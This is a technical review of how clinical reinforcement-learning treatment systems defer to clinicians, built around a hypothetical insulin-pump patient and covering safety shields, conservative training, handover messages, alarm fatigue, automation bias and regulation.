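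The experts in this test were simulated, and Pearson designed them to be less affected by the noise than the model was. The experiment is therefore based on the assumption that people handle unfamiliar cases better than the model does, which is plausible for corrupted data but less certain for a disease that the clinician has never treated. The switch also checks only whether the case looks unfamiliar, so a treatment system would need a second switch based on residuals.

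### When the cost of a handover changes

SLTD uses one fixed cost and one model of the clinician's behaviour at each time step. Recent work relaxes these assumptions, but mostly for problems other than treatment.

Mou and colleagues model the expert's reliability as changing over time. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers to predict how reliable the next answer will be. In tests with simulated experts on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it outperformed ordinary learning to defer. On a ward, though, staff may not learn for hours or days, if ever, whether a clinician's dose was right, so the recent record would often be empty.

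The cost also depends on how busy the clinicians are, which the section on what happens after a handover covers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats experts as a queue with limited capacity, so a handover costs more when other cases are waiting. In SLTD, this would mean adding the queue length to the state and letting $c$ depend on it.

Control can also switch back and forth when a patient stays close to the threshold. If the estimated probability for Ruth is 0.52 at 15:00, 0.48 at 16:00 and 0.51 at 17:00, a system with $\tau = 0.5$ hands control to the nurse, takes it back and hands it over again. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) includes a cost for switching in either direction, so the person keeps control until returning it is clearly worthwhile. A simple version for a hospital would hand over above 0.5 and take control back only below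 0.3.

Sometimes the system can ask a question and keep control. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* distinguishes such clarification from deferral, and recommends asking when the expected information is worth more than the interruption. At 15:00 the system could message the nurse to ask whether Ruth is about to exercise. Suppose the answer would settle whether she will be unusually sensitive. Even if the simulator's estimate of that chance is only 2%, the answer would be worth about 0.35 points on the risk scale, because the system could then stop the pump only when necessary. If the penalty is 0.1 for a message and 0.5 for a handover, the system should send the message. If the true chance is 20%, the answer is worth about 3.5 points, ten times the value based on the simulator's estimate.

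## Restricting the system's actions before a handover

Instead of handing over control, the system can limit itself to safer treatments. Some limits take effect during training and others at the bedside. These limits reduce the number of handovers, but most depend on the same simulator or records as the policy.

### Pessimism during training

A policy trained in a learned simulator tends to find the treatments whose benefits the simulator overestimates. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, counter this by subtracting a multiple of the simulator's uncertainty from every reward:

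$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

If $u$ is never smaller than the simulator's true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalised value in the simulator can't exceed its value in reality. The reasoning is similar to that of the simulation lemma. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, values lie between 0 and 10. Misplacing a share $u$ of the probability then changes the discounted value of the next state by at most 0.9 × 10 × $u$, so $\lambda = 9$ is large enough. In Ruth's case, the simulator's probability that she was unusually sensitive was 2% instead of 20%. That error of 0.18 gives a penalty of about 1.6, which is more than the maximum reward for the step.

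Such a strict penalty could rule out useful treatments, and nobody knows the true error. Yu and colleagues set $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts, and they let the developers choose $\lambda$. They acknowledge that this estimate of the error has no theoretical guarantee. It also can't reveal a mechanism that all the networks lack.

*MOReL* (2020) uses a hard limit instead. Where the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold, the simulated patient moves to a permanent "halt" state with a large negative reward, so the policy learns to stay away. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends such courses with a reward of zero. This would have the opposite effect on Ruth's glucose risk scale, where all rewards are zero or negative, because the policy could avoid further losses by steering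 towards states where the simulator is unreliable.

The threshold that triggers the halt state could also trigger a handover at the bedside. A soft penalty, like the one in Nanayakkara and colleagues' score, never triggers a handover by itself. Neither approach replaces a check for unfamiliar patients. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that successful penalties track prediction error more closely than they track distance from the training data, and can be low even far from that data.

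### Staying close to recorded practice

Conservative Q-learning applies a similar penalty without a simulator. In the simplest case, a table with one value for each state and treatment, each update lowers the value of the policy's preferred treatment by

$$\alpha\left(\frac{1}{b} - 1\right)$$

where $b$ is the share of clinicians who chose that treatment in that state and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the reduction is 0.01 for a dose that 90% of clinicians chose and 9.9 for one that 1% chose. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, the policy's estimated value is then no higher than its true value. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) uses a stricter method, which excludes any treatment whose estimated probability under clinicians' practice is below a threshold.

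Both methods reduce the chance that an untested dose will require a handover, but they hardly affect Ruth's usual dose at 15:00.

*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to pumps that support patients whose hearts can't move enough blood. Clinicians lower the pump level in steps as the heart recovers. The records covered 379 patients for an average of 65.5 hours each. The policy, CORMPO, uses the past hour of 12 measurements to choose one of eight pump levels for the next hour.

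CORMPO estimates the density $p(s,a)$, which is high when the records contain many similar combinations of patient state and pump level. Its penalty is

$$u(s,a) = \tau - \log p(s,a)$$

where $\tau$ is the cut-off for a familiar combination. Rare combinations lose reward and common ones earn a bonus. Tumay and colleagues prefer density because MOPO's penalty also rises with chance variation, which makes a policy too cautious about patients who are unpredictable but well represented in the data. When they added noise to synthetic training data, MOPO's reward fell by 10.6% and CORMPO's by less than 0.1%.

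With the real records, CORMPO scored 0.69 on a reward based on blood pressure, heart rate and pulsatility, compared with 0.56 for the clinicians' decisions and 0.37 for MOPO. It also made fewer abrupt changes. But all these scores come from a simulator that Tumay and colleagues built from the same records and also used to choose the penalty weights. The simulator's rewards were mostly higher than those in the records, by up to 60%. This inflates the clinicians' score as well, so some of the error cancels in the comparison, but errors about pump levels that clinicians rarely tried would not cancel. In one simulated course, CORMPO raised the pump by five levels at once, and the predicted blood pressure fell to the critical threshold. A penalty makes such actions less likely but doesn't prevent them.

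CORMPO's guarantee assumes that the simulator's error grows as the data become sparser, apart from a small error that is the same everywhere. A mechanism missing from the simulator can make this constant error large, even where data are plentiful. At CORMPO's discount factor of 0.99, a simulator that misplaces 0.5% of the probability at every step weakens the guarantee by as much as the largest possible value.

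### Letting the clinician choose

An advising system can return several treatments instead of one. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) calls this a set-valued policy. The paper argues that treatments may be almost equally good for survival, a common reward in this research, but differ in side effects or invasiveness. The clinician can weigh these differences.

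The clinician might pick any treatment in the set $\pi(s)$, so its value assumes the worst choice at every step:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \min_{a \in \pi(s)} Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

A treatment belongs to the set if $Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)V^*(s)$, where $V^*$ is the best achievable value and $\zeta$ is the acceptable loss. With $\zeta = 0.05$ and a best achievable chance of survival of 80%, the system offers every treatment that gives at least 76%. For a patient whose best chance is 20%, the cut-off is 19%. A fixed margin of 4 points would allow treatments that reduce this patient's chance by a fifth, to 16%.

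Small losses can add up over a course of treatment. If the system judged each dose assuming the best later choices, a clinician could lose 5% at each of the AI Clinician's 18 steps and end up with about 40% of the achievable value. Tang and colleagues' rule instead calculates $Q^{\pi}$ assuming the worst later choices, which keeps the total loss within 5%. They prove that exactly one such policy exists if patients can't return to an earlier state and rewards are never negative.

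Offering the clinician a set of doses can replace a handover when the doses have similar estimated values and the clinician knows something the reward leaves out. It doesn't help when the estimates are wrong. In the earlier vasopressor example, the survival estimated from the records was 74% without the drug and 66% with it, although the drug helped. With $\zeta = 0.05$ the cut-off is 70.3%, so the system would offer only the worse option, withholding the drug. Including every treatment in the set would avoid this, but it would amount to deferral.

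### Treatments that rule out recovery

Some mistakes need a firmer limit because no later decision can repair them. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) studies dead-ends, states from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. The method uses records to estimate how likely each treatment is to lead to a dead-end, then limits how often a policy may choose it. If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

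Two networks estimate the risk, one learning from deaths and the other from recoveries. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends both to predict a distribution of outcomes, so a warning can depend on the worst ones. It used records of 6,188 sepsis patients, of whom 836 died. During training, it gave extra weight to the deaths.

A hospital would want the handover to come before the dead-end, while a clinician can still change the outcome. The risk estimates are useful for timing the handover, but hidden confounding can distort them, as in the vasopressor example. Calling a clinician when the estimate is high is therefore safer than banning the treatment.

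### A shield that forecasts each action

A shield works at the bedside and needs no change to the policy. The predictive shield that Kwon and colleagues tested checks a policy's recommended insulin doses and meals every five minutes:

1. It takes the policy's most likely insulin doses and pairs each one with every available meal size.
2. A neural network forecasts the patient's glucose under each pair.
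3. The shield penalises any pair whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper limit set below 180.
4. If glucose is already below 60, the shield pushes the policy to recommend rescue carbohydrate, such as 15 grams, and penalises all insulin doses regardless of the forecast.

The forecast check pauses between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small errors in that range made the shield recommend carbohydrate repeatedly. Ruth's glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, so it would pass through this range in ten minutes, from 15:49 to 15:59. The rescue step would start five minutes after her glucose reached 70 mg/dL, and a nurse would still have to bring the juice.

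The threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70. Let $\hat G_t(a)$ be the forecast under treatment $a$, $G_t(a)$ the actual glucose, and $\varepsilon$ the margin. Kwon and colleagues' theorem assumes that

$$P\left(\max_t\left[\hat G_t(a) - G_t(a)\right] \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1-\alpha$$

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast is never more than $\varepsilon$ too high over the whole period. If the shield permits a treatment, glucose stays at or above 70 with at least that probability, because a forecast of at least 80 that is at most 10 too high means that actual glucose is at least 70.

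### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only treatments that the shield has checked and not flagged, but the shield as implemented can still let the policy choose others. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of a flagged treatment's probability, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Subtracting 5 divides the odds of choosing that treatment by about 148. Suppose the policy would choose a dangerous dose 99% of the time and a safe one otherwise. If the shield flags the dangerous dose and subtracts 5, the odds drop from 99 to 0.67, so the policy still chooses that dose 40% of the time. Subtracting 10 reduces this to 0.4%.

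If the shield flags every treatment it has checked, it penalises them all equally, so their odds relative to one another don't change. Treatments it never checked become more likely, unless another rule penalises them. A hospital could prevent both problems by blocking flagged and unchecked treatments. The system would then hand over whenever no permitted treatment remained.

The margin is another weak point. Kwon and colleagues set it at 10 mg/dL, about twice the network's typical forecast error of 4.4 mg/dL. But in a separate test on unseen patients, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL in adults with type 2 diabetes who used a pump to 30 mg/dL in children with type 1. If the errors are normally distributed and centred on zero, a forecast at any one moment is too high by more than the margin about 16% of the time in the first group and 39% in the second. The theorem's $\alpha$ must be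 at least as large as these rates. Lowering it to 5% for the children would require the shield to flag any forecast below about 132 mg/dL.

Conformal calibration on real patients could set a better margin, but its guarantee would again hold only on average, while the theorem requires the forecast to be reliable in the current situation.

### Gains and failures in simulation

The table shows how the shield changed time in range on unseen virtual patients, in percentage points. The last column gives the change in glucose variability (standard deviation divided by mean) for type 2 patients without a pump. Higher variability is worse.

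| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump | Variability, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 | +4.4 |
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 | −2.8 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 | +5.0 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 | −7.3 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 | −3.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 | +5.5 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 | −1.5 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 | −0.5 |

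The gains are largest in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where the shield raised time in range to 95% for CPO and 93% for PPO-Lag.

PCPO stayed below 50% in every group, because a shield that only changes the probabilities of the actions a policy proposes can't make a bad policy good. A hospital should switch such a policy off, since handing over only its worst decisions would still leave the rest to the policy.

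Glucose variability rose with three algorithms in patients without a pump. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to rescue carbohydrate, which raises glucose abruptly, and consider it a reasonable trade-off for avoiding dangerous lows. But episodes of high glucose also became more common, rising from 0.7% to 3.6% with TRPO-Lag.

A simpler shield with fixed rules, such as stopping insulin doses when glucose is below 100 and falling, prevented low glucose better than the predictive shield. With CPO in type 1 diabetes, the fixed rules cut low-glucose events from 12.4% to 1.8%, while the predictive shield cut them to 5.5%. However, the fixed rules raised high-glucose events from 0.3% to 7.1%, while the predictive shield lowered them to 0.2%. Because the fixed rules use only current measurements and recent insulin doses, they may still be the better backup when a hospital distrusts the forecasts.

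The predictive shield intervened in 28% to 34% of decisions for every algorithm except PCPO. With a decision every five minutes, that is 81 to 97 interventions a day for one patient. No ward could handle that many if each one were a handover instead, so a shield is valuable for routine corrections even if it can't deal with every emergency.

### When the forecasts share the simulator's error

Kwon and colleagues trained the forecasting network on data from the same simulator in which they tested the shield. The network adapts to each patient using recent readings, but this reduced its error by only 1% to 10%. The simulator's exercise equations use heart rate, but the network doesn't receive it as an input. Kwon and colleagues also warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

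At 15:00 such a shield would forecast a glucose of about 130 mg/dL for Ruth at 17:00 and let the pump continue. If the walk makes her unusually sensitive to insulin, her glucose will be 70 mg/dL, and the forecast will be 60 mg/dL too high, six times the margin. Neither the policy nor the shield takes the walk into account, so the dose passing the shield's check is no evidence that it is safe.

The system therefore needs a deferral rule that compares the forecasts with real readings. Based on the theorem, it could hand over when a forecast is too high by more than the margin. By 15:30 Ruth's forecast is 27 mg/dL too high, so the guarantee no longer applies to her and the system should call a nurse.

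With ordinary errors of 10 mg/dL, a margin of 10 mg/dL would cause about eight false alarms a day at half-hour intervals. A margin of 20 would cause about one, but the shield would then have to flag every forecast below 90. A wider margin therefore means fewer handovers but more cautious treatment.

### Reversible actions

Waiting is acceptable when somebody can notice a problem with an action and reverse it early enough for the reversal to work before the action causes harm.

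At 15:00 the system could pause Ruth's basal flow for an hour and wait for the next reading. If her chance of being unusually sensitive is 2%, the pause adds 0.5 points on the risk scale, the same as the handover penalty in the earlier example. If the chance is 20%, the pause lowers the risk by 2.9 points. The pump can restart at any time, but the pause can't last long because Ruth's body makes almost no insulin. An extra dose would be a poor choice while waiting because nobody can undo it. By 15:30 it would be too late for a pause, so the system has to call the nurse immediately.

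Weaning a patient from a heart pump allows more time to wait. According to Tumay and colleagues, the manufacturer suggests lowering the pump setting by two levels at a time and checking for deterioration after each reduction. If blood pressure falls, clinicians can raise the level again. An automated system could make one small reduction and hand over to clinicians if the patient didn't respond as predicted.

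Even a reversible action needs a check at the right time. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, point out that harm can occur between decisions. Their method chooses the treatment and the time of the next check together, within a maximum delay, and requires a safety margin large enough to last until that check. In their experiments, this method was safer and more effective than checking at equal intervals.

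If Ruth's glucose could fall by at most 2 mg/dL a minute, the next check could wait 15 minutes after a reading of 100 and 30 minutes after a reading of 130. The hospital should estimate that maximum rate from real patients' data, including some recorded during exercise, because a simulator that doesn't model exercise would underestimate it.

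## What happens when the clinician takes over

At 15:30 the system gives up control of Ruth's pump and calls a nurse. Whether that protects her depends on the next 24 minutes. The nurse has not been watching the pump, may be busy with another patient, and could make the wrong decision.

### What the nurse needs to know

A clinician who takes over from an acting system did not make the recent treatment decisions, so the message has to explain them. Ruth's nurse needs something like this:

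| Information | Ruth at 15:30 |
|---|---|
| Current state | Glucose 118 mg/dL, falling by 2 mg/dL a minute |
| Recent treatment | 6 units of insulin with lunch at 13:00, then a basal flow of 1 unit an hour, now paused |
| Drug still active | About 4 units of insulin |
| Reason for the handover | Glucose is 27 mg/dL below the prediction, perhaps because of exercise or a sensor fault |
| Time left | 24 minutes until glucose reaches 70 mg/dL, or 14 if the sensor is running late |

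The active insulin is easy to leave out, but it changes the decision. A glucose of 118 mg/dL is normal, and a nurse who sees that the pump has already paused might think the problem is solved. Ruth still needs sugar because 4 units of insulin remain active. The reason for deferring should also be something a person can check. A nurse can't act on an uncertainty score of 0.31, but can answer "falling faster than predicted: is she exercising?" at a glance.

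It is less clear whether the message should include the dose the system would have chosen. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, argue that this depends on the kind of uncertainty. If the evidence doesn't favour one treatment, a list of options is useful. If the patient is unlike the training data, the system has no sound basis for a recommendation, and the clinician might follow it anyway. In their survey of 136 US prescribers, 71% wanted a list of options in the first situation and 15% wanted only the clinical data. In the second, 37% wanted options and 47% wanted only the data. These preferences came mostly from one university hospital system and don't show which message leads to better treatment.

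### What the system does until someone responds

The system also needs a safe default, which is the treatment it gives while it waits for the clinician. The best default depends on which mistake would cause harm sooner. For Ruth, the default is to pause basal insulin, because low glucose would develop within minutes, while high glucose would take hours. Suddenly stopping a vasopressor could make a patient's blood pressure collapse, so the system would normally keep the last infusion rate. If the system only advises, the clinician's last order stays in force, although it may be four hours old.

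No default action stays safe for long, because Ruth will need insulin again and a fixed vasopressor rate becomes wrong as the patient's condition changes. Each default therefore needs a time limit, and the system needs a second person to call if the first doesn't answer. If Ruth has only 14 minutes and the system waits four minutes for each person to answer, two unanswered calls leave six minutes.

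### Thirty-six handovers a day

On a ward with 20 patients, a system that makes a decision for each patient every 4 hours would make 120 decisions a day. If it deferred 30% of them, it would hand over to a clinician 36 times a day, or once every 40 minutes on average. At 10 minutes each, these handovers would take 6 hours of clinician time. If clinicians could make each decision themselves in 3 minutes, all 120 would also take 6 hours, so the system would save no time.

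The average also doesn't show queues. If the system makes its decisions for all 20 patients at once, about six handovers arrive together. With one clinician spending 10 minutes on each review, the sixth patient waits 50 minutes for theirs to start. If deferrals are independent, ten or more will arrive together about twice a week, and the tenth patient will wait 90 minutes. Staggering the decisions to one patient every 12 minutes solves this, because the clinician can finish each review before the next one begins.

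Staggering helps much less when the deferrals have a common cause. If the laboratory changes how it measures lactate, the residuals could jump for every patient, and the system might defer all 20 decisions. The last patient would wait more than three hours if these arrived together, and staggering them would still leave the clinician spending 10 of every 12 minutes on reviews. One message about the laboratory change would be more useful than 20 about individual patients.

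False alarms add to the burden. Suppose that 6 of the 120 doses would be harmful and the deferral rule catches 5 of them in its 36 handovers. The other 31 handovers are unnecessary. A rule that defers only 10% of decisions would make 12 handovers and might catch 4 harmful doses. But if frequent calls tire staff so much that they respond properly to only 70% of the 36, they will stop 3.5 harmful doses on average, fewer than the 4 they would stop by responding properly to all 12. A fixed penalty per handover, like the $c$ in SLTD, does not account for this effect because each extra call also makes staff less attentive to the others.

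Families with glucose sensors have a similar problem. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a review, describes a survey in which about 25% of parents and caregivers admitted not responding to repeated alarms. Prescribers also seem to think a bad alarm is worse than none. LaRocco and colleagues asked them to rate the safety of two systems relative to one that never calls a clinician, on a five-point scale from much less safe to much more safe. The system with calibrated confidence scores averaged 3.7, and the one with uncalibrated scores averaged 2.1.

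### Clinicians also make unsafe decisions

A handover replaces the system's errors with the clinician's. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of error for the AI Clinician. It defined four sepsis treatment decisions that experts considered hazardous, then counted them in intensive-care records.

| Situation | Hazardous decision | Times the situation occurred | Clinicians made the hazardous decision |
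|---|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of excess fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians in three of the situations, and the difference in the third row was not statistically significant. In total, the clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the AI Clinician made 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, which lowered its total to 18,929.

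Some of the clinicians' decisions were probably reasonable. Clinicians may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and the records probably include some dying patients whom staff had decided not to treat aggressively. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how often clinicians make mistakes.

The original system had no fixed rules against obviously dangerous doses, according to the researchers' own account, *Rewards and reprimands* (University of York, 2022). The penalty made the system less likely to choose such doses but did not rule them out. If the system handed all the remaining hazardous decisions to clinicians, they would take over 1.9% of decisions, or about two a day on the 20-patient ward. But clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated in about half of the recorded cases, so the handover message should name the hazard as well as return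 control.

### Whether clinicians stop a bad dose

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for six patients with sepsis, then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written the recommendations, and two of the six recommendations were extreme underdoses or overdoses.

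The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if the system were about to carry them out automatically. Counting requests for a senior opinion, they would have stopped or questioned 92% of the unsafe ones, leaving about 6 of 76 to reach the patient unchallenged.

At these rates, physicians on the 20-patient ward would stop 5 of the 6 harmful doses and 33 of the 114 good ones, making them about as accurate as the invented deferral rule with its 31 false alarms. Physicians on real wards could do worse, since those in the study had no time pressure and knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that their extreme doses may have been easier to spot than typical errors. When the nurse argued for one of the unsafe recommendations, two junior physicians changed their minds and accepted it.

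Clinicians miss subtler errors more often. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received error-free ChatGPT answers scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received answers with planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT.

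*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an even larger effect in a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms. When the supposed AI suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

The physicians in the simulated ward may have done better partly because they chose their own doses before they saw the recommendation. A handover could work the same way, with the system hiding its dose until the clinician has entered one. However, none of these studies compared this approach with showing the recommendation first, and it would take time that Ruth doesn't have.

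Explanations may not help clinicians much. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked the gaze of 19 of the physicians in the simulated ward. The screen showed four kinds of explanation, including the predicted change in mortality and the most influential training examples. Physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not clearly look more at the explanations when a recommendation was unsafe. The sample was too small to rule out a difference.

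### Advice and uncertainty in difficult cases

Deferral by an advising system rests on the assumption that no advice is better than weak advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Its system recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among similar past patients, and does not use reinforcement learning. In a test on 6,928 patients, the recommendations had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' treatments overall, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

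Sivaraman and colleagues then gave 228 critical-care physicians written cases of this difficult kind. Five specialists had rated all the possible treatments in advance.

| Advice shown | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
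| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice differed significantly from no advice, so the study doesn't show that weak advice helps. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, for example keeping the fluid dose but changing the vasopressor. Some said the advice made them think harder about the patient, and withholding it would remove that prompt.

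Physicians given advice also chose the recommended treatment more often, 26.8% of the time compared with 8.0% without advice. This is a danger because the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Showing a list of options, which LaRocco and colleagues' respondents favoured for ambiguous cases, brought no clear benefit in this study.

Another approach is to show the advice with its uncertainty. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT on six written cases, three of them with planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, so the display changed decisions, but the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light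 from that of the benchmark figure.

The ratings came from three other language models, and a treatment system would need an equally independent source of ratings. A light based on disagreement among Ruth's five networks would have been green at 15:00, because all five shared the simulator's mistake. A green light then could have made the nurse less careful than no light at all. A light based on residuals would have turned red at 15:30.

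In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants reported less confidence in their decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty. Lower confidence may be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but on a ward it could delay treatment.

### Loss of practice

A system that handles 70% of decisions leaves clinicians with less practice and a harder mix of cases. The evidence on whether AI erodes skill is mixed and comes mainly from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible polyps. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study in which doctors' unassisted detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into use.

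*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss of skill. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%, but the increase almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between the doctors. The study included too few doctors to rule out a moderate loss of skill.

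These doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves. Clinicians working with a system that makes treatment decisions itself would stop making most dosing decisions, so they might lose more skill. A hospital could assign them a tenth of the routine decisions for practice. On the 20-patient ward, this would add about eight decisions a day to the 36 handovers.

### What insulin pumps have shown

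Automated insulin pumps have handed control back to their users for years. According to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, the MiniMed 670G became the first such system on the market in 2017. It uses a proportional-integral-derivative controller, which calculates insulin from how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. This isn't reinforcement learning, because the controller doesn't learn a policy from rewards, so the pump's history is evidence about handovers but not about learned treatment policies.

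When the pump's checks failed, it left automatic mode and the user had to take over. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* reports an average of 5.8 exits per child per week, often because of prolonged high glucose. The pump makes a decision every five minutes, so this is a deferral rate of only 0.3%, but 20 such patients would still produce about 17 handovers a day.

*Closed-loop systems*, a review of users' experiences, cites figures showing that 33% of adults stopped using the system within a year and 30% of children within six months. The main reasons were sensor errors, too many alarms, and the work of checking and calibrating the sensor with fingersticks. Handovers to the user were only part of this burden, so these figures don't show how many people would have continued if the pump had handed over less often.

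People who keep an automated insulin delivery system may still use its automatic mode less over time. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, the share of time children spent in automatic mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 63% after six months. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* suggests that exits from automatic mode in the first one to three months could help identify users who are having difficulty. A hospital could monitor handovers from the system to clinicians on each ward in the same way.

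The manufacturer, Medtronic, designed the next version to leave automatic mode less often and to give small correction doses by itself. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022) tested it in 157 people aged 14 to 75. It stayed in automatic mode 94.9% of the time and left it 1.2 times per person per week. At that rate, 20 patients would need three or four handovers a day.

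About 0.3 of those weekly exits happened because users turned automatic mode off. Another 0.5 happened when a temporary fallback called Safe Basal timed out because nobody had calibrated or replaced the sensor. Safe Basal did what a safe default should do by giving users time to fix the problem before the pump handed over control.

The drop from 5.8 exits to 1.2 is hard to interpret because the two trials covered different age groups and more than half of the people in the later one had already used an automated system. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a trial that compared the two versions directly. The newer version gave fewer alerts and kept glucose in range for longer, with a similar amount of time below range. The time below range matters because a pump could also give fewer alerts by failing to flag real problems.

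### What the rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control covers devices that adjust treatment automatically using sensor readings. It recommends, but does not require, that developers build in a fallback mode for when automatic control can't continue safely. It also recommends that they consider whether users will rely too heavily on the device or lose track of the patient's condition.

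Different guidance covers software that advises clinicians. LaRocco and colleagues note that the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices still relies on a person to interpret the output and make the final decision. They object that the draft calls for average performance figures, which don't show a clinician how reliable a particular recommendation is. By mid-2026 the agency had not cleared any service that prescribes drugs autonomously.

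Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need approval from an independent body. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest, so the date may have changed.

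Neither the FDA guidance nor Article 14 sets a maximum number of handovers per clinician or a response time, so hospitals have to set their own. A stop button alone would not protect Ruth at 15:30, because it can't remove the insulin already in her body.

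## Testing whether deferral is reliable

A hospital that sets its own limit on handovers needs to know what it would gain or lose by changing that limit. No single figure can show this, because a deferral rule might catch most bad doses only by calling clinicians constantly, or might call them too late to help.

### Measures of deferral

On the 20-patient ward, the system made 120 decisions a day, and 6 of its doses would have been harmful. The rule with 36 handovers caught 5 of the 6, so its *missed deferral rate* was 17%. It also handed over 31 of the 114 harmless doses, an *unnecessary deferral rate* of 27%. The rule with 12 handovers missed 33% of the harmful doses but handed over only 7% of the harmless ones.

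These rates ignore what the clinician does next. Suppose clinicians give a harmful dose in 1 in 5 of the difficult cases, meaning those where the system's own dose would be harmful, and in 1 in 30 of the rest. The number of harmful doses per day then depends on the deferral rate:

| Deferral rate | From the system | From clinicians | Total | Total with random handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
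| 10% | 2 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

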